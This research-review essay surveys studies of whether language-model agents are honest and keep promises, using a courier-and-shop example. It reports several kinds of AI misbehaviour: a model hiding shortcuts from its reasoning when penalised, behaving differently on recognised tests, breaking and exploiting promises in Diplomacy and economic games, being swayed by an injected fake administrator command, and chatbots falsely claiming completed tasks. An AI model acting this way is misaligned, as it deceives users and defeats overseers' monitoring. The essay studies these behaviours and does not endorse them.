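If training penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model can learn to stop writing it. Google found an instance of this, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. The run was small and separate from any production model. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

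Suppose the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, and take 100 at the start.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The model was taking more shortcuts overall, and about four times as many without mentioning them in its reasoning. Yet an auditor who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would see a 10% improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would see a much larger one. In a comparable run without the penalty, the language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

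Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Such a policy protects against deliberate pressure inside one company, but customers in an open market can create the same pressure without training anything. If shops rejected every courier whose reasoning mentioned misleading a customer, owners would switch to models that did not write such things down, whether or not those models were more honest.

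A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Exame reports an OpenAI study that checked whether six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. They did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled episodes of real use. MASK avoids placeholder names like "John Doe" and "ABC Company" to try to prevent such recognition. But as developers use a test more widely, their models have more chances to learn what it looks like.

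### Whether language models have beliefs

All of these methods assume that the model has a belief to find. The objection is that a language model may only produce the words that suit each prompt, in which case its answer to a neutral question is no better guide to its "real" view than its answer under pressure. Ren and colleagues accept that a model that believes nothing cannot lie, at least on the usual definition.

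They reply that a functional notion of belief is enough. In this sense, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if it says so when asked and also gives directions to Paris when someone wants to travel from the south of France to the capital. A trustor can leave open whether the model believes this as a human would. Their reply is close to McCarthy's defence of ascribing beliefs to machines.

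If a language model has no stable beliefs, its answers should shift with irrelevant changes of wording, and what it says in one task should poorly predict what it does in another. A model with functional beliefs should use the same information wherever it is relevant, including in tasks where it isn't directly asked for that information.

So far the evidence favours the functional view for some beliefs and some models. In MASK, larger models passed the consistency checks more often. A small network trained on the board game Othello keeps an internal representation of the board, which is hard to explain if the network only matches words to words. The models that secretly took their user to be female used this when translating, though not always, and the earlier models used it far less reliably.

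The poor results with trained lies are harder to interpret. There may be no common state of "knowing that this is false" for a detector to find, as a sceptic would argue. Or the state may exist, but fine-tuning changes how the network represents it, as the recovery of the Did-You-Lie probe suggests.

Role-play gives the sceptic a better argument. A model told to play a loyal salesman may adopt the salesman's view of the van for the whole conversation, then answer differently once it is out of the role. The belief that matters to the shop is the one that affects where the van goes. If the part of the system that assigns vans treats the van as booked while the salesman sincerely calls it free, the courier as a whole has misled the shop, even if no single component lied.

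A trust model can accommodate both positions by scoring sincerity only where the language model's answers are stable. Suppose an auditor with the courier's full instructions asks whether the van is free, then whether any job would prevent it from leaving at ten, and the two answers conflict each time. In that case, the courier's message to the shop was bullshit rather than a lie, and the shop should seek confirmation elsewhere before sending the rival van away.

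## Whether language-model agents do what they say

A shop can compare what a courier says with what it does, even if the shop cannot find out what the courier's language model believes. Researchers have made this comparison using questionnaires, economic games and the board game Diplomacy. Their results depend heavily on what they count as saying and as doing.

### Opinions and matching choices

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, compiled 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions. The first question in each pair asks for a view, such as whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The second asks what the model would do in a particular situation, for example as a summer-camp counsellor who can plan either a competitive obstacle course or a team challenge. The consistency score is the share of pairs in which both answers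 express the same view, so a model that guesses scores about 0.5.

They tested 12 models, the newest of which date from 2024. These are the scores of four of them:

| Model | Opinions | Personal values | Ethical values | Economic theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
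| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

If a model's views decide both answers in a share g of the pairs and it guesses in the rest, its score is g + (1 − g)/2. GPT-4 Turbo's average score of 0.76 gives g = 0.52, so its views would have guided its choices in only about half the pairs.

But a high score doesn't prove that a view guided the choice, because the ethical questions have a right answer. A model that picks the right option 90% of the time in each kind of question, with no connection between its answers, would match in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs, which is almost GPT-4 Turbo's score.

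Not every mismatch is a failure of coherence. In one pair, a model may say that all children should have to finish their education before they start work, and then, as a careers adviser, steer a struggling pupil towards job training. A person could defend both answers. In another pair, the model is asked whether making its parents proud has been one of its main goals in life, and then has to play a young professional with a job offer. The model has no parents, so we can infer little from its first answer about how it should play the young professional.

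Xu and colleagues report that alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences, worsens the inconsistency. Their consistency scores don't clearly support this, because the score rose in three of the five model families compared before and after this training. A second measure, which compares the probabilities a model gives to the options, did worsen. Before the training, a model may favour one option by 55 to 45 in the first question and the other by 55 to 45 in the second, so its answers differ but both preferences are weak. Afterwards, it is more likely to favour different options strongly.

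A training experiment gives better evidence that stated views and choices can be separate. Training models to reverse their stated opinions changed the matching choices much less often than the opinions themselves, and many of the choices that did change moved away from the new opinion. Training on several matching situations for each opinion helped, raising one small model's score from 0.71 to 0.86.

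The "deed" in this test is only another answer to a question. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) extends the approach to 56 values in 132 scenarios. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, ask models how they would behave if the input changed. This is closer to a courier saying what it will do if a job falls through.

### Forecasts in a trust game

In the trust game, the first player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player chooses how much to return. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had three language models role-play various invented people as the first player. Beforehand, they asked each model how traits such as age, education or openness would affect a person's behaviour in the game.

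They then compared the predicted order with the actual one. For instance, if a model predicted that older people would send more, the researchers checked whether it sent more when it played older people. They used 50 characters and measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the median over nine traits.

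| What the model had to predict | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of trust, without the game's rules | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Order of trust, with the rules | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Dollars sent, with the rules | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Access to the rules did not improve the predictions. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that asking for dollar amounts gives the more accurate order, but for the smallest model it gave the least accurate one. Some of these correlations are very coarse. Citizenship, for example, has only two values, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1 with two of the methods and −1 with the third.

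The researchers also put each model's own predictions into its instructions before it played. This raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to almost zero for Gemma.

In a second experiment, each model forecast what it would send over several rounds to a partner that always returned $1, $3 or $5 if it could. The researchers measured the average gap between the forecast and the amount sent. If a model forecast $5 for each of three rounds and then sent $5, $3 and $1, the average gap would be (0 + 2 + 4)/3 = $2. For most combinations of model and partner, the gap grew as the model forecast further ahead, up to six rounds.

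The trust game tests how well a model predicts what it will do. A courier that says "I usually take the south bridge" and then takes the north one has misjudged its own habits but has not broken a promise. Testing whether a model keeps its word requires letting it make a promise to another agent.

### Agreements between Diplomacy programs in 2022

Diplomacy suits this purpose because its rules let players break the agreements they negotiate. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied programs that had learned the game by reinforcement learning and used no natural language. The programs could agree on contracts for the next turn. Some contracts barred the two sides from attacking each other, and others specified both sides' exact moves. When contracts were binding, programs that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often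 as programs that could not.

The researchers then let programs break their contracts. *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022) describes two kinds of program that do so. A "simple deviator" agrees to a contract, then chooses its move as if the contract did not exist. A "conditional deviator" works out its best move assuming that its partner will comply. Even the simple deviators won almost three times as often as programs that always kept their contracts.

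The simple deviator in effect forgets its promise, while the conditional deviator exploits its partner's trust. The researchers could tell them apart because they wrote both programs, but a partner that saw only the contract and the move that broke it could not.

Some programs defended themselves by refusing to negotiate with anyone who had broken a contract with them. Others retaliated by changing their own goals to reduce the offender's chances. Retaliation worked better, and when most of the players retaliated, simple deviators won less often than programs that kept every contract.

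A third kind of deviator learned from experience how to play against programs that retaliate. It kept more than 99.7% of its contracts and gained a slight advantage by breaking the rest, mostly late in the game, when it had much to gain and its victim could do little in return. This program would get an almost perfect score on the share of promises kept, even though it kept them only while doing so was to its advantage.

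Meta's CICERO, which appeared the same year, negotiated with people in ordinary English. Its makers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (2023) examined game transcripts and found that CICERO betrayed allies once an alliance no longer helped it win.

### Promises by language models in Diplomacy

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets general-purpose language models play Diplomacy without the special training CICERO needed. They tracked the promises of four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises in France's messages, and a second compared them with the orders France gave next, counting a promise as broken if France violated it or failed to act on it.

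| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To attack together | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Overall, Gemini broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi broke 51.2%. Little of this difference is due to Kimi making far more promises to attack, which all four models often broke. If Kimi had made the same mix of promises as Gemini but still broken each type at its own rate, it would have broken about 48%.

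Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom, but part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to issue a correct order. The game software rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders, and support orders were a particular problem, so some of the apparent betrayals may have been failed attempts to help. The judge also looked only at the next set of orders, so it could count a promise to attack in two turns' time as broken.

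The judging also adds some uncertainty. When the researchers ran the judge on 50 messages at three settings, its verdicts agreed 84% of the time.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports much better results for Diplomacy messages, with over 98% matching the player's stated objectives. But this measure compares a model's messages with its aims, not its moves. A player that aims to take Munich and promises Germany peace to get closer to the city could score well.

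### Announced moves in simpler games

In Diplomacy it is hard to measure what a player gained by breaking a promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used six small games whose payoffs can be calculated exactly. The prompt listed the move a model had publicly announced and the other players' announcements, and the model then chose its actual move. Across nine models, the move differed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

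This rate is high partly because the tests covered every possible set of announcements, including some that no sensible group would carry out. In one game, five agents decide whether to go to a bar, which is fun only if fewer than half of them go. Suppose three have announced that they will go. If all three do, each loses 5. If one stays at home instead, it loses nothing and the other two gain 10 each. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain by it without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

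The researchers also assigned the announcements instead of having the models make them. An agent might reasonably treat a promise as less binding when someone else wrote it in the agent's name.

A second study by the same group removes this problem. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then chose its move. These are the lowest and highest rates at which each model broke its announcements when all five agents used that model:

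| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on whoever makes the least effort, so misleading the others is rarely useful. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner 5 more in enjoyment than a cheap one but adds only 1.2 to that diner's share of the bill. Each diner therefore does better by ordering the expensive dish, although each gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap one and only 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

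GPT and Llama agents broke their announcements equally often in the Diner's Dilemma, but only the GPT agents exploited the others by doing so. They said they would order the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, whereas Llama agents announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which left the whole group better off.

### Whether partners notice and withdraw trust

After each round of these games, every agent saw who had kept their word and gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5. The scores broadly matched how well the agents had kept their word. In groups of Claude agents playing the Diner's Dilemma, all announcements were false in the first round, but only 6% were false in the second. Average trust rose from 1.00 to 2.92 over the game. GPT agents kept misleading one another, and their trust in each other stayed close to 1.

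Trust could rise without the agents becoming more cooperative. When Claude and GPT agents played together, nearly all at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, while everyone still earned 2 per round. The agents now resembled the honest egoists in Schillo's simulation, who were selfish but reliable about what they would do.

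Seeing the broken promises did not protect every agent, and a trust score is likewise of little use to an agent that does not act on it. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round while the others averaged 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. When the Claude agents announced that they would order the cheap dish, Llama ordered it, but they then ordered the expensive one. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. *When Agents Lie* attributes this to how the models interpreted announcements: Llama seemed to treat them as commitments, while the other two models seemed to treat them as just talk.

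In other experiments, players had reason to distrust each other from the start. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two players, 15 models made many diplomatic offers over 54 matches but agreed to peace only once. They may have avoided peace because it ended the match in a draw and the prompt encouraged them to win, rather than because they suspected each other of lying. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, players read in their instructions that messages were not binding and that their counterpart might not follow through. If both sides know this, a player that acts differently from its message has hardly broken a promise.

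### Possible causes of a mismatch

A courier that says one thing and does another may have planned to deceive the shop. It may also have lost track of its promise, received new instructions, or stated a view that never influenced its actions. Each cause needs a different test.

*When Agents Lie* offers the most direct evidence of deception, because each agent writes a private plan before making its announcement. In the games where GPT and Llama broke their announcements most often, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the plan. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice, only 4.5% of GPT's broken announcements contradicted its plan, so it usually departed from its plan after announcing. The plan is also text the model wrote, and may not reflect what produced the move. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what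 it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, which had no planning stage, used another model to review the explanations for 20,428 broken announcements. Most of the explanations showed little or no awareness that the model was breaking its announcement. This is consistent with the model choosing the action with the best payoff, but a model's explanation can also omit its reasons.

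**The model may have forgotten its commitment.** Both studies repeated the announcement in the prompt just before the model chose its move, so their models can't have lost it. In Diplomacy, however, a promise could get lost among many messages. Repeating the promise just before the model acts would be a good test. If the model keeps its promise only when reminded, the problem is probably memory. In the trust game, a similar reminder helped the two Llama models but not Gemma.

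An agent may break its word because its prompt has changed. Xu and colleagues reworded 50 questions of each type in five ways and found that models mostly gave the same answer, so wording alone doesn't explain their low scores. New instructions have a larger effect. When Duffy and colleagues told Mistral Small to play more aggressively, the share of its orders that kept a unit in place fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. A model given such instructions halfway through a game could easily break a promise of neutrality it had made sincerely. The new instructions can also come from an opponent. In another experiment by Duffy and colleagues, players put a fake administrator's command into their messages to win over hostile powers, and it worked 31% of the time. To tell whether a changed prompt led the courier to break a promise, an auditor needs a record of everything it read between the promise and the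 deadline.

**The stated view may never have guided action.** The training experiment by Xu and colleagues is the most informative evidence on this possibility. If training reverses what a model says but its choices stay the same, the stated view probably did not produce those choices. Their main test compares answers only once, so it cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model held the view but applied it badly.

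An agent may also break a promise because it was never able to keep it, a cause that none of these designs set out to test. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots 293 requests such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." A chatbot that runs only when the user writes to it cannot do this. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models falsely promised to do such things, or falsely claimed to have done them, in 45.9% of their replies. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%. Telling the small models about their limits cut these failures by nearly half. This cause is the easiest to identify, because an auditor only has to compare the promise with the tools the agent had at the time.

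| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Study that comes closest |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | the private plan already contradicts the promise | *When Agents Lie* |
| Forgotten commitment | a reminder restores the match | Mannekote and colleagues |
| Change of prompt | the action changes when only the instructions do | Duffy and colleagues |
| View that never guided action | reversing the stated view leaves the choices alone | Xu and colleagues |
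| Inability | no available tool could do what the agent promised | Tang and colleagues |

A count of broken promises, as in Diplomacy, cannot separate any of these.

### Whether consistency carries over to other tasks

A trust score is useful only if an agent's past consistency helps predict whether it will keep its next promise. Within a single kind of test, it sometimes does. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest break rate of the four Diplomacy models for every type of promise. In the questionnaire by Xu and colleagues, the 12 models rank similarly on opinions and on economic theory (rank correlation about 0.79). But the economics questions have right answers, so the similar ranking may mainly show that more capable models do better at both.

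The models' ranking by how often they break their word can also change between games with different incentives. In Weakest Link, Claude never broke its word and GPT did so 15.3% of the time. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, Claude broke its word 61.9% of the time and GPT about 29%. The GPT figure is calculated from its unplanned breaks, which made up 27.9% of its choices and 95.5% of its breaks. A shop that chose Claude based on Weakest Link would therefore have the less reliable model for a task that resembled the Volunteer's Dilemma.

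A record can also go out of date within one game. Claude's false announcements in the Diner's Dilemma fell from 100% in the first of ten rounds to 6% in the second, and then stayed between 12% and 28%. A test of only the first round would have greatly overestimated the rate in later rounds.

The questionnaire, the trust game and the repeated games all used different models, so these studies can't show whether a model that scores well on a questionnaire also keeps its promises. Finding out would require testing the same models on all three. In the games, models are also told to maximise their own payoff, an instruction that a courier's owner may or may not give. *When Agents Lie* warns against treating its rates as estimates for agents in ordinary use.

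The variation between games is another reason for a trust model to score promises kept under little temptation separately from promises kept under strong temptation. The shop should also start a new record when the courier's owner replaces the language model or changes its instructions, since either change can affect the courier's behavior without changing its name.
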